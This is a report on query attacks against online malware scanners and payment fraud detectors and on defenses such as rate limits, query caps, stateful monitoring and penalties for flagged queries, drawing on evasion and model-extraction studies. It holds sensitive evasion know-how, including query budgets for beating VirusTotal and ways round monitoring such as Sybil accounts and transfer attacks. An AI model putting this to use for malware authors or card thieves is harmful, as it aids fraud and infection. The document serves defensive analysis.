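# Query limits and query monitoring for online malware and fraud detectors

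## What a scanning service answers and what an attacker learns from it

An online malware scanner takes a file from a user and returns a judgement on whether it is malicious. A fraud detector takes the details of a transaction and returns a judgement on whether the payment is likely to be fraudulent. Many of these services respond to queries from strangers. Anyone with a web browser can submit a file to VirusTotal, a public scanning site, and anyone with a card number can attempt a payment in an online shop.

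Criminals also benefit from that openness. A malware author whose file is flagged as malicious can keep changing and resubmitting it until the answer changes. A query is one submission and its answer, and a query attack uses the answers to change a sample step by step until the detector accepts it. Defenders can try to build a detector that is harder to fool. They can also cap queries, charge for them, ban the accounts behind them or watch for sequences that look like probing.

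### From file to verdict

When a user submits a file to VirusTotal, the site first computes the file's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, and searches its database for a match. If it finds none, it forwards the file to outside security vendors. *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025) reports 71 such vendors. Changing a single byte changes the hash, so every variant an attacker submits counts as a new file and gets a fresh analysis.

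Each vendor's engine then applies its own methods. *MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) describes the usual design of an engine built on machine learning. The engine reduces the program to a list of *M* yes-or-no features, such as whether it calls a certain system function, asks for a certain permission, or contacts a certain network address. These form a feature vector, a row of ones and zeros. A classifier, a model trained on programs known to be malicious or benign, turns the vector into a score for how likely the program is to be malicious. If the score reaches a threshold, the engine reports malware.

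Vendors tend to set this threshold high because even a low false positive rate can produce many more false alarms than real detections. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate files or queries that a detector wrongly flags. If a company's computers hold a million benign files and 50 malicious ones, a rate of 0.1% produces 1,000 false alarms, at least 20 for every malicious file detected. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that a high threshold also makes evasion easier. If the engine flags only files that score 0.90 or more, a malware author only has to lower a file's score to 0.89, which doesn't require making the file look harmless.

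Payments go through similar stages, and more than one party judges them. According to documentation from Stripe, a payment processor, the bank that issued the card considers signals such as spending habits, account balance and card data. Stripe's own detector, Radar, also evaluates the payment. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* describes models that use hundreds of risk factors, plus data from other businesses on the network, to produce a score from 0 to 99. By default, a score of 65 or above means elevated risk and 75 or above means high risk. Radar blocks high-risk payments and allows elevated-risk ones, which merchants on some plans can queue for human review.

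### What comes back

At minimum, a detector returns a hard label, malicious or benign. It may also return a score, the number behind that verdict. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on remotely hosted models by which of these they use. Decision-based attacks use only labels, while score-based attacks use the model's confidence to guide their changes. With a score, an attacker can see that a change helped even if the detector still rejected the sample.

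Radar's score goes to the merchant, and the person at the checkout learns much less. When Stripe declines a payment on suspicion of fraud, it advises merchants to show the customer the same message as for an unexplained decline. It gives the same advice for lost and stolen cards. Other decline codes identify the exact problem, such as a wrong security code, a wrong postal code or an expired card. An honest customer who mistyped a digit needs that detail, but it is just as useful to a thief filling gaps in stolen card data.

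VirusTotal returns the verdicts of many engines at once. *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations in Online Malware Detection* (2025) counts 76 engines from 72 vendors. For each engine, VirusTotal's report gives a category, the engine's name, version and last update, the detection method, and the name of any malware found. The number of engines that flag a file works like a score, even if no engine reveals its own. In the example in VirusTotal's *Reports*, 44 of 60 engines flag the file. If only 31 flagged an attacker's next variant, the attacker would have good reason to think the change had helped. The count is noisy because engines can time out or fail to process a file type. Users must also decide how many engines have to flag a file before they treat it as malicious. *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting* requires at least four, but a user with another cut-off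 could classify the same file differently.

Some answers come with an explanation. VirusTotal's *How it works* notes that the site displays each engine's detection label, which often names a malware family. VirusTotal's reports also summarise what the file did when it ran in a sandbox, a sealed test environment. Stripe gives merchants "risk insights" into why a payment got its score. Explanations help analysts check false alarms, but they also suggest to an attacker which part of the sample to change next, which would otherwise take several queries to find out.

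### A probing run

The following run is invented. The detector flags any file that scores 0.90 or more but returns only hard labels, so the attacker never sees the third column.

| Query | Sample submitted | Score inside the detector | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | 0.98 | Malicious |
| 2 | With change A | 0.98 | Malicious |
| 3 | With change B | 0.94 | Malicious |
| 4 | With changes A and B | 0.94 | Malicious |
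| 5 | With change B made twice | 0.91 | Malicious |
| 6 | With change B made three times | 0.87 | Benign |

The detector returns the same label for the first five queries. After query 4, the attacker therefore can't tell that change B is working and change A is doing nothing, so query 5 is partly a guess. If the detector had returned scores, the attacker would have dropped change A after query 2 and skipped query 4. A real attacker chooses among far more than two changes, so scores can save them many more queries.

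Researchers repeat such runs over many samples and report the success rate, the share of attacked samples that the detector ends up accepting as benign (some papers call it the evasion rate). They usually also fix a query budget, the number of queries the attacker may make, because a success rate means little unless the budget is known.

In query 6, the detector receives a file that scores 0.87 and lets it through, as it would any benign file with that score. The file contains no record of the five earlier rejections. A threshold of 0.85 would have caught this variant, but it would also have flagged every benign file scoring between 0.85 and 0.90, and the attacker could still have evaded it by making change B a fourth time. A defense that judges each input alone, which the literature calls stateless, cannot avoid this problem.

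The six queries together look quite different because they are near-copies of one file, sent in close succession, and most are judged malicious. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) bases its defense on the hypothesis that the sequence of queries in an attack can be distinguished from the sequence in ordinary use. The paper studies image classifiers, where an attack moves in small steps. An attacker who sees only labels must also sample many points around the current image to find out which way to move. Withholding scores therefore slows the attacker down and also makes them submit more of the near-duplicates that a monitor can look for.

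*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) compares attacking a model through repeated queries to guessing passwords on a login page. The login page locks the account after several failures and raises an alert, whereas research on attacks against machine learning has mostly let the attacker guess without penalty. The paper found that all 31 defenses against evasion in a widely used IBM toolkit either filter inputs or change the model, and none locks out a user or raises an alert after repeated failures.

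### Getting one sample through, or copying the detector

The attacker in the run above wants only to get one sample accepted, which is called evasion. An attacker may instead want to copy the detector by collecting enough answers to learn how the model decides, which NIST calls model extraction. The attacker submits many different inputs, records the answers and uses these pairs of inputs and answers to train a surrogate model, a local stand-in for the target.

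Researchers at Silent Break Security copied the detector of Proofpoint, an email security company whose system attached the model's outputs to the headers of the emails it scanned. Eykholt and colleagues recount that the researchers sent a large number of emails, collected the scores, trained a copy and used it to design messages that got past the real detector. A detector can also be copied without leaked scores. Staff at Kaspersky, testing their own company's malware detector, trained a working copy from its malicious-or-benign answers. Both cases were demonstrations by researchers rather than crimes.

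An attacker trying to evade a detector has to query it for every new sample. One who copies the detector sends many queries at the start but few or none afterwards, since the attacker can then test new samples on the copy. An evasion attempt produces a cluster of near-duplicate queries, whereas someone copying a detector wants inputs that are as varied as possible, so a monitor that looks for near-duplicates may well miss them.

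### Feature vectors and working programs

Much of the evidence on query attacks comes from images, and files differ from images in ways that affect both attackers and defenders. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but a program either calls a system function or does not. As Rashid and Such note, nobody can add 0.05 to a function call. A modified malicious program must also still run and do its damage.

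This is why attacks in feature space, which change the row of ones and zeros that the classifier reads, are distinguished from attacks in problem space, which change a real program that must keep working. A feature-space experiment can show that a classifier would accept a certain vector without showing that anyone could build malware with that vector. NIST cites work in which methods developed for images produced infeasible examples when applied to security data. MalProtect's tests are in feature space. Such results probably overstate what an attacker can do, since in practice the attacker has to build and check a program before each query. Card thieves face a similar constraint, since they can choose the amount and the shop but cannot rewrite the card's spending history.

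### Levers and counters

A defender can act on queries in four ways. The simplest is to answer fewer of them. A rate limit caps how many queries one account, address or key can make in a given time, which reduces the number available to an attacker.

The defender can also make answers harder to obtain by charging for each query or making accounts difficult to replace. Chen and colleagues assume that opening an account takes something like a valid credit card or phone number, and they cancel the account when their monitor detects an attack. They measure their defense by how many accounts an attacker has to use up. A flagged query, one that the detector judges malicious, can also bring a penalty such as throttling, a ban or a human review. In the invented run, the attacker would have faced such a penalty five times.

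A third option is to give less informative answers, such as labels in place of scores or Stripe's uniform decline message. VirusTotal's *Private Scanning* goes further, giving customers who want to keep a file confidential an analysis of it but no verdicts from the antivirus engines. Less informative answers also hurt honest users, such as a software developer who needs to know which engine wrongly flagged their program.

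The last option is stateful detection, which stores past queries and compares each new one with them. The system records a collision when a new query is too similar to a stored one, and enough collisions suggest that someone is probing the detector. The monitor also produces false positives. Chen and colleagues set its false positive rate at 0.1% but concede that practical use may require a lower one. They also warn that storing users' queries creates a privacy risk.

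Attackers can counter query limits and monitoring in three ways. They can spread queries across many accounts controlled by one person, called Sybil accounts, so that no single account reaches a cap or shows a pattern. They can use query blinding, which transforms each query so that it looks unrelated to earlier ones but still gets a useful answer. Or they can use a transfer attack, in which they work out the changes to a sample on a surrogate model and send only the finished sample to the real detector.

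Transfer attacks are difficult for query defenses because the service never receives a run of queries to detect. Chen and colleagues say that their monitor cannot detect an attack prepared entirely offline, and they propose pairing the monitor with a detector trained to resist such samples. However, a sample that fools the surrogate may not fool the target.

NIST holds that defenses need testing against strong adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defense in mind, because the field has a long record of publishing defenses that stronger attacks then broke. Eykholt and colleagues accept that an attacker will suspect some kind of monitoring, but they object to tests that give the attacker the details. An attacker who does not know how far back the query store reaches has to guess, and will be detected if the guess is too short or waste queries on cover traffic if it is too long.

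## How many queries an evasion attack needs

A query cap stops an attack only if the attack needs more queries than the cap allows. The number needed varies widely and depends largely on what the attacker knows before the first query. Ten queries are enough to locate a single threshold, attacks on image classifiers can take tens of thousands, and one recent attack on Android malware detectors averages fewer than eight.

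### Searching for one threshold

Suppose a fraud filter blocks every payment above a secret limit between $0 and $1,024, and returns only "accepted" or "blocked". A thief who tries $512 learns which half of the range contains the limit. The thief next tries $768 if the filter accepted the payment, or $256 if it blocked it. Each result halves the remaining range, so ten queries shrink it from $1,024 to $1.

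This method is called binary search. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) gives the number of steps as log₂(*G*/*η*), rounded up, where *G* is the width of the starting range and *η* is the precision the attacker wants. No method needs fewer steps in the worst case. Doubling *G* or halving *η* adds one query. Searching a range of just over a million dollars to within one dollar would take twenty queries.

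A defender therefore can't protect a single threshold for long by keeping it secret. Even with a cap of five queries, the thief could narrow the threshold down to a $32 range.

### From one feature to thousands

Most detectors weigh many features, and some features are harder for an attacker to change than others. A spammer can easily reword a greeting but needs to keep the link to the shop. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek asked how many queries an attacker needs to find an easy change that evades the detector. The attacker starts with one sample that the detector flags and one that it accepts, and can query the detector for the label of any other sample.

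The cost of a modified sample *x* is usually a weighted sum, *A*(*x*) = Σ *c*ᵢ·|*x*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ|, where *a* is the sample the attacker would ideally send and *c*ᵢ is the weight given to a one-unit change in feature *i*. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any sample the detector accepts. The attacker tries to find an accepted sample whose cost is at most (1 + *ε*) times this minimum. If *ε* is 0.1, the cost can be up to 10% above the minimum.

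Lowd and Meek found efficient methods for evading linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and flag the sample if the total is too high. They observed that the attacker only has to change one feature. Suppose a dollar spent on changing feature A lowers the total by 2, and a dollar spent on feature B lowers it by 5. Any money spent on A would lower the total more if spent on B, so the cheapest evasion changes only B. The attacker therefore has to find the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost.

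A simple way to find a near-minimum-cost evasion is to run a binary search along each feature separately. With *D* features and *L* steps per search, this takes about *D* × *L* queries, provided the attacker knows in which direction to move each feature. If the attacker's initial upper and lower estimates of the minimum cost differ by a factor of 1,024, the formula in Nelson and colleagues gives seven steps to get within 10% of the minimum and ten to get within 1%. For a detector with 10,000 features, this tenfold gain in precision raises the total from 70,000 to 100,000 queries, whereas doubling the number of features would double the total.

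Nelson and colleagues extended the theory to detectors that divide all possible samples into two sets, at least one of which is convex. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Linear classifiers meet this condition, and so do anomaly detectors that draw a sphere around normal behaviour and flag everything outside it. For these detectors too, the number of queries is at most polynomial in *D* and *L*, so it grows no faster than a fixed power of each. For linear classifiers, one of their algorithms also needs fewer queries than Lowd and Meek's method.

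A detector can be easy to evade even when it is practically impossible to copy exactly, because the attacker does not have to learn where its whole boundary runs. Mapping the boundary of a general convex set can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features, which is impractical for a detector with thousands of them. Finding one sample that evades the detector and stays close to what the attacker wants to use takes far fewer queries.

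These guarantees assume that the detector never changes, and that the attacker knows its features and can submit any combination of them. Nelson and colleagues accept that these assumptions may not hold in practice. They also do not account for concealment, though they note that starting the search from the malicious sample itself makes the attacker's intentions much easier to infer.

### Why programs take fewer queries than images

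Published attacks on image classifiers commonly use hundreds to tens of thousands of queries per image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and the attacker usually wants to change them so slightly that a person would not notice. An attacker who sees only labels often starts from an image that already fools the classifier, then uses most of the queries to make it look more like the original.

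A malware author has less reason to keep the change small. Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) argue in *DroidBreaker* that a malicious app has to get past the detector but need not look normal to a human analyst. Some earlier researchers required that it look plausible. Without that requirement, the attacker can make many changes between queries and stop as soon as the detector accepts the app.

Discrete features shorten the search further. A yes-or-no feature has only one other value, so the attacker doesn't have to tune the size of the change, and a single change can shift the score a lot. Attackers on Android also know many safe changes in advance. For example, copying code from a benign app into a malicious one can, in principle, turn features from 0 to 1 without altering the malicious code.

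If none of the changes available to the attacker moves a sample across the threshold, more queries won't help. This is one reason success rates in malware experiments tend to level off after a few dozen queries or fewer.

### Evasion with labels alone

McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, measured how well an attacker can evade a detector that returns only hard labels. Their attacker does not know the target's design, features or training data, and first trains a surrogate model on separate data. The attacker then uses reinforcement learning to train a program against the surrogate. At each step, the program can either add a piece of code from a benign app or submit the sample. It gains a reward for evading the detector and loses a little for every change and every detection, so it learns to submit only when a sample has a good chance of passing.

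After practicing on a surrogate detector, the program attacks the real target with at most twenty queries per sample. The targets covered seven detector designs, from a linear model to neural networks, and three feature lists of 379 to 11,912 entries. The surrogate could differ from the target in design, features and year of training data. With seven designs, three feature lists and two years for each detector, there are 7 × 7 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 1,764 combinations of surrogate and target. The data came from 224,965 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2024, and the test used only malware that every detector had caught before the attack.

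McFadden and colleagues compared REPLICANT with a random search and three earlier attacks. APG picks the changes that contribute most to lowering the score. AdvDroidZero, published in 2023 by He, Xia, Zhang and Ji, arranges possible changes in a tree and uses each new score to reassess which branches look promising. EvadeDroid tries pieces of code at random and keeps those that lower the score. In the table, "matched" means the surrogate and target share a design, feature list and training year, but not the training data.

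| Attack | Success, matched | Mean queries, matched | Success, all 1,764 settings | Mean queries, all settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 96.6% | 3.6 | 78.8% | 7.4 |
| APG | 77.7% | 6.5 | 65.2% | 9.3 |
| AdvDroidZero | 61.5% | 10.6 | 61.5% | 10.6 |
| EvadeDroid | 69.7% | 9.9 | 56.6% | 11.7 |
| Random search | 62.6% | 10.0 | 59.4% | 10.4 |

The result for random search may matter most to someone setting a query cap. Random search chose what to add and when to submit at random, yet it did better than EvadeDroid across all settings and almost as well as AdvDroidZero. The learned strategy added about 19 percentage points, but most of the success seems to come from having a good stock of code to insert. An attacker with such a stock can do well within twenty queries without a sophisticated search.

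The comparison is somewhat unfair to the earlier attacks. AdvDroidZero and EvadeDroid expect a target that returns scores, but the target in this test returned only labels, so they had to take scores from the surrogate. Those scores became less reliable the more the surrogate differed from the target. REPLICANT also became less successful as the two diverged, though it had the highest success rate both in the matched settings and across all settings. When design, features and training year all differed, it still succeeded 73.0% of the time, with an average of 8.5 queries. In those conditions, its success rate was lowest, at 41.1%, against DRMD, a detector itself built with reinforcement learning.

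Detectors also become easier to evade as they age. REPLICANT evaded 70.0% of the time on malware from the target's own training year, 78.7% on malware from the following year and 95.4% on malware three years newer. These figures cover only malware that the detectors caught before the attack. Detectors trained on 2021 data missed 63.8% of the 2022 malware with no attack, so an attacker with a new sample often needs only one query. Here an app counts as malware if at least two VirusTotal engines flag it. With a threshold of four engines, the detectors missed 46.9%.

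McFadden and colleagues worked out in advance how each piece of code changes the features, then ran these attacks in feature space, so attacks on real apps would probably succeed less often. They did not test a commercial scanner.

### Programs that still have to run

Scano and colleagues checked whether apps modified in this way still work. They built the apps, ran a random sample on a physical phone and compared the system functions each app called before and after the changes. Apps that APG produced installed but did not run until the researchers repaired the attack's code, and even then a sizeable minority behaved differently from the originals. REPLICANT uses a similar stock of transplanted code, so it probably has the same problem.

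DroidBreaker, their own attack, makes smaller changes. It adds individual permissions, function calls or web addresses, or disguises existing ones. When the attacker has no inside knowledge of the detector, DroidBreaker relies on the scores the detector returns. It first uses up to six queries, one for each kind of component, to learn which kinds affect the score most. It then combines the most promising changes, keeps the best results and recombines them.

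The next table averages success over the detectors that Scano and colleagues tested, four on apps from 2018 and three on apps from 2020 to 2022, with 100 malicious apps in each set. The figures in brackets estimate how often an app would both evade detection and behave as before. In the phone tests, 46 of 50 DroidBreaker apps behaved as before, compared with 28 of 50 AdvDroidZero apps.

| Query budget | DroidBreaker, 2018 apps | DroidBreaker, 2020–2022 apps | AdvDroidZero, 2018 apps | AdvDroidZero, 2020–2022 apps |
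|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96% (88%) | 85% (78%) | 69% (39%) | 11% (6%) |
| 20 | 96% (88%) | 89% (82%) | 80% (46%) | 21% (12%) |
| 30 | 96% (88%) | 91% (83%) | 83% (48%) | 28% (16%) |
| 40 | 96% (88%) | 92% (84%) | 84% (48%) | 31% (18%) |

DroidBreaker achieves nearly all of its success within ten queries. On the newer apps, raising the budget from ten queries to 40 increases the success rate by seven percentage points, almost entirely because success against one detector, APIGraph, rises from 66% to 85%. Reducing a cap from 40 queries per sample to 20 would barely affect this attack. A cap below six would prevent the attack from completing its opening survey, though an attacker who expected such a cap could presumably use a shorter survey.

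AdvDroidZero's results show that an attack's success rate at a given query budget can vary widely. With a budget of twenty queries, it succeeded 80% of the time on the older apps, 21% on the newer ones and 61.5% in the REPLICANT experiments. To count as malware, an app in the newer set had to be flagged by more than ten engines, compared with more than four for the older set, so the newer samples may be more blatant. The detectors were also more accurate on the newer set. A defender who based a query cap on any one of these results could be badly wrong about another detector or another year's malware.

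Scano and colleagues also tested DroidBreaker against VirusTotal with a budget of ten queries, using the number of engines that flagged an app as its score. On average, the share of the roughly 70 engines that flagged an app fell from 27% to 13%. Just signing the same app with a new certificate, which changes its hash but not its code, accounted for part of that drop, lowering the share to 22%.

Even with detections halved, about nine engines still flagged the average app, which is more than enough for a user who treats four detections as proof of malware. But an attacker whose victims all use the same antivirus product only has to evade that one engine, and ten queries were enough to evade many of the engines.

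### A detector that held out longer

A third experiment from 2026 suggests the opposite. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) attacked AdvDA, a Windows malware detector that its operators retrain every month to keep up with new threats. AdvDA converts each file into an image and classifies it with a neural network. The attack, MalGuise, reroutes function calls inside a program through added code that has no effect of its own, and uses the detector's score to decide which calls to reroute next.

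MalGuise could run up to 240 search steps per file, getting a score for a new variant at each step, but it evaded AdvDA only 13% of the time on average. As a check, Li and colleagues ran the same attack on MalConv, an older detector that reads the raw bytes of a file, and it succeeded more than 90% of the time. They think small local edits to a program almost disappear in AdvDA's image of it, so the score hardly changes and gives the attacker little information to guide the search.

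The 13% is probably low, because the test included only malware that all nine versions of the detector had caught, and such malware tends to be the most obvious. AdvDA was also not robust in general. Every attack succeeded when the attacker knew the whole model and could alter its image input directly, though this attacker did not have to produce a working program.

Retraining a detector on malware that has evaded it can make an attack even harder. Li and colleagues reduced MalGuise's success rate from 13% to 5% by adding such samples from the most recent month to the training data. McFadden and colleagues tried something similar on Android and found that the protection depends on the attacker having no code pieces that the defender lacks. When both had the same half of the available pieces, a version of REPLICANT with full access to the detector succeeded 8.7% of the time. When the attacker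 could also use the other half, its success rate rose to 91.3%.

The three studies differ in what they required of the attacker and how realistic their tests were:

| Attack | Answer needed from the target | Tested on | Commercial scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | Label | Feature vectors, with known effects of real code | None |
| DroidBreaker | Score | Real Android apps, some of them run on a phone | VirusTotal, ten queries |
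| AdvDroidZero, as Scano and colleagues ran it | Score | Real Android apps, many of them broken | None |
| MalGuise, as Li and colleagues ran it | Score | Real Windows files, scored by a local model | None |

None of these tests included a service that throttled the attacker or monitored queries for signs of probing. Scano and colleagues leave attacks designed to evade such defenses to future work.

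### What a label, a score and an explanation reveal

A query count is hard to interpret without knowing what the detector returns. A hard label has two possible values, so ten labels can distinguish at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities, which is why the thief in the payment example could not have used fewer than ten queries. A score from 0 to 99 has a hundred possible values, so two scores could in principle distinguish 10,000 possibilities. In practice they reveal less, because successive scores tend to be similar.

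With labels from the linear detector with 10,000 features, the search along each feature took about 70,000 queries to get within 10% of the smallest change that evades detection. With exact scores, the attacker submits the original sample, then resubmits it with one feature at a time changed by one unit. The difference between each new score and the original score is the changed feature's weight, so 10,001 queries reveal every weight.

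Suppose the detector explains its verdict with the gradient, a list of how much the score would change for a small change in each feature. For a linear detector, the gradient is the list of weights, so a single query reveals all 10,000. The score returned with it determines the one remaining constant, which gives the attacker an exact copy of the detector. With a more complicated model, the gradient describes the model only near the submitted sample, so the attacker would have to query again after moving away from it. Explanations for users are usually less complete and may name only the few features that mattered most.

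Scano and colleagues provide some evidence of how much knowing the gradient helps an attacker evade malware detectors. With the gradient, the DroidBreaker attack always evaded Drebin, a linear Android detector, by changing an average of one feature. Evading SecSVM, a version of Drebin hardened against such attacks, took an average of 6.2 changes. With only scores, DroidBreaker altered an average of more than 300 components per app, though that average covers a wider set of detectors.

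In its opening survey, DroidBreaker uses the detector's scores to estimate roughly which features matter. On one detector, the survey reduced the number of candidate changes from 14,418 to 3,080, and the attack did much worse without it. But knowing which features matter helps only if the attacker can change them. EAGLE, an earlier attack guided by explanations, modifies only permissions and function calls, and Scano and colleagues expect it to have little effect on detectors that also use other features.

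Hiding scores may only slightly hinder a well-prepared attacker. McFadden and colleagues ran two versions of REPLICANT against undefended detectors over several years of malware. The version with scores, full access to the detector and no query limit averaged 99.9% success. The label-only version, which had none of these advantages, averaged 93.9%, six percentage points lower.

The label-only version worked without scores because it had already learned from tens of thousands of trial runs on the surrogate, none of which count towards its average of 7.4 queries. An attacker without a surrogate would have to do more of that learning on the real detector, where the operator can see the queries. The average also weights every query equally, although an attack that succeeds on its eighth query has already had seven samples flagged as malicious, and a service can penalize the attacker for each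 one.

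## Query caps, rate limits and the cost of a flagged query

The experiments above gave the attacker a budget of ten or twenty queries for each malicious sample. A scanner cannot easily enforce a per-sample budget, because a variant's hash does not link it to the original sample. The scanner can count how many queries an account makes in a minute or a day, but that count is the same for an attacker who submits eight variants of one file and a user who submits eight unrelated files.

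### Three ways to count

The simplest way to enforce a limit of 60 queries a minute is a fixed window. A counter resets to zero at the start of each clock minute and goes up by one with each query, and the service refuses further queries once the counter reaches 60. But a user can send 60 queries in the last second of one minute and 60 more in the first second of the next, so 120 get through in two seconds.

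A sliding window prevents this. The service refuses a query if it has already accepted 60 from the same user in the previous 60 seconds. To do this, it must store the time of every recent query, whereas a fixed window needs only one running total per user.

A token bucket gives each user a store of tokens that refills at a steady rate up to a maximum. Each query uses one token, and the service refuses queries when the bucket is empty. If the bucket holds 60 tokens and gains one per second, a user who has been idle can send 60 queries at once and then one per second. A smaller bucket allows smaller bursts at the same long-run rate.

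| Limit of 60 queries a minute | Most in any 2 seconds | Most in any minute | Most in any hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | 120 | 120 | 3,660 |
| Sliding window | 60 | 60 | 3,600 |
| Token bucket holding 60 | 62 | 120 | 3,660 |
| Token bucket holding 10 | 12 | 70 | 3,610 |

These differences matter for preventing server overload, but they do little to stop a query attack. An attacker who changes a sample step by step has to wait for each answer before choosing the next change, so a burst of 120 queries is not much use. Someone copying the detector can prepare thousands of inputs in advance and would benefit from bursts, but all four limits allow almost the same number of queries over an hour. The daily or monthly total matters more in both cases.

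### Whose queries count together

The service also has to decide which queries count toward the same limit. It can group them by API key (the code a program sends to identify itself), account, network address or device. A limit per key fails if one account can hold several keys. A limit per address can restrict a whole office that shares one connection, and an attacker can get around it by renting more addresses. A limit per device depends on identifiers that an attacker may be able to reset or fake.

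VirusTotal runs a service that lets AI agents look up files and links on a user's behalf, and it counts their queries by account or by agent token. All connections under one account share the same allowance, so opening a second connection doesn't allow more queries. Repeated lookups count each time, as do lookups of files that VirusTotal has never seen.

When a user reaches the limit, the service usually returns an error. VirusTotal's *How consumption quotas are handled* lists the error code as 429, the standard web response for too many requests, and says that daily quotas reset at midnight UTC. A service could instead delay its answers, require proof that the user is human, or suspend the account. An error only delays the attacker, who can continue from the same point the next day.

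### How many attacks fit into a free account

VirusTotal sets the following limits on automated access:

| Access | Per minute | Per day | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public API | 4 requests | 500 requests | Free |
| Service for AI agents | 60 queries and 20 uploads | 1,000 queries and 500 uploads | Free |
| Paid plans | Set by the licence | Set by the licence | From $5,000 a year |

The figures for the public API come from VirusTotal's *Public vs Premium API*. The price is the starting rate for VT Lite, a plan for small teams with low API volumes that VirusTotal (2025) announced when it overhauled its tiers. Large organisations can buy a higher quota.

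A program needs one request to upload a file and at least one more to fetch the result, so 500 requests a day allow at most 12 attacks of twenty queries each. At four requests a minute, the 500 requests would take just over two hours. The service for AI agents counts uploads separately from lookups, so its 500 uploads would allow 25 attacks, with two lookups available for each result.

Many attacks need fewer than twenty queries. Scano and colleagues, for example, gave DroidBreaker ten queries per app when they tested it on VirusTotal. To stop a ten-query attack from finishing within a day, VirusTotal would have to cut its free daily quota from 500 requests to fewer than 20, and the attacker could still finish the next morning. A daily cap does limit how many samples an attacker can process. At 12 samples a day per account, someone who wanted to disguise 1,000 samples a day would need 84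 free accounts.

The free daily limit is 91% lower than it was in June 2016, although the limit per minute is the same. The documentation for *virustotal*, a software package for querying the site, lists the limits at that time as four requests a minute and 5,760 a day. Four requests a minute for 24 hours is 5,760, so the daily limit added no further restriction.

VirusTotal forbids users to register several accounts to get around the public API's limits, and applies the same rule to its service for AI agents. Its *Terms of Service* (2021) also forbid using the site to test antivirus products, and let the company introduce new limits without notice and remove users at any time. These terms are unlikely to deter a malware author, but they let VirusTotal close an account without proving that its owner committed a crime.

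### What official guidance expects of a cap

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defenses against them, recommends limiting the total number and rate of queries a user can make. It lists this as a defense against query attacks, against training a surrogate model, and against people who run up a provider's costs with inputs that take a lot of computing. ATLAS describes a cap only as limiting or slowing a query attack, which is consistent with the arithmetic above.

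A draft requirement from HITRUST, which publishes a framework for certifying organisations' security, covers limits on both the number and the rate of calls to an AI model. One of its stated aims is to "hinder experimentation" by attackers. A service needs both limits because a rate that seems low per minute can allow thousands of queries a day, as VirusTotal's old quota did.

NIST wants defenses tested against attackers who plan around them. For a query cap, that would mean an attacker who knows the limit, spreads queries over several days and opens new accounts when they are worth the expense. None of the malware experiments in the previous section included such an attacker.

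### Why a rejection costs more than a query

A cap treats all queries alike, although the answers have very different consequences for the attacker. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that research on query attacks has made the same mistake by counting only the total. A social network expects its users to upload holiday photos, and thousands of them raise no suspicion. A few uploads that its filter flags as pornographic can get the account suspended. The paper therefore measures the cost of an attack as

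cost = *Q*ₜₒₜₐₗ × *c*₀ + *Q*flagged × *c*flagged

where *Q*ₜₒₜₐₗ is the number of all queries, *Q*flagged is the number that the detector flags, *c*₀ is the basic cost of any query, and *c*flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one.

To estimate how much more a flagged query costs than an ordinary one, Debenedetti and colleagues looked at Facebook's and Twitter's published rules as they stood in 2023. Facebook stopped users from posting for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but let them put 1,000 photos in a single album. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day and suspended accounts for "repeated violations", which the researchers guessed meant five to ten. From these figures, they estimated that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. This is an educated guess, since platforms reveal little about how they enforce their rules.

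The standard attacks on image classifiers do badly by this measure. The next table gives the median number of queries per image that each attack needed to fool a common classifier with a change of a fixed size. The first four attacks limit the overall change to the image, and the last two limit how much any single pixel can change.

| Attack | Flagged queries | All queries | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
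| OPT | 4,975 | 9,731 | 51% |
| Boundary Attack | 3,843 | 4,555 | 84% |
| Sign-OPT | 1,528 | 2,873 | 53% |
| HopSkipJump | 953 | 1,752 | 54% |
| HopSkipJump, per pixel | 1,789 | 3,591 | 50% |
| RayS, per pixel | 244 | 328 | 74% |

These attacks search along the detector's boundary, so at least half of their queries are flagged. Each step of a binary search has about an even chance of landing on the flagged side, and about half of the random points that some attacks sample near the boundary also land there.

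### Trading rejections for queries

An attacker can reduce the number of rejections by approaching the boundary from the side the detector accepts. Debenedetti and colleagues compare this to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. Someone with many eggs can use binary search, but someone with only one has to start at the bottom and go up a floor at a time.

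The thief from the previous section, who is looking for a secret payment limit between $0 and $1,024, has the same choice. Binary search takes ten payments, and the filter blocks five of them on average. Going up from $1 in steps of $1 takes about 512 payments on average but triggers only one block. A thief who can risk two blocks can go up in steps of $32 until the first block, then return to the last accepted amount and go up in steps of $1 until the second. The table gives the average cost of each method, counting 1 for every payment and an extra 1, 10 or 1,000 for every block.

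| Method | Payments | Blocks | Cost if a block adds 1 | Cost if a block adds 10 | Cost if a block adds 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | 10 | 5 | 15 | 60 | 5,010 |
| Steps of $32, then $1 | 33 | 2 | 35 | 53 | 2,033 |
| Steps of $1 | 512 | 1 | 513 | 522 | 1,512 |

Each method is the cheapest in one of the three cases. A defender who makes rejections more expensive therefore pushes the attacker towards methods that need more queries, which a cap can then restrict. (In a real shop, the thief would also run into rules on how often someone can try a card, which a later section covers.)

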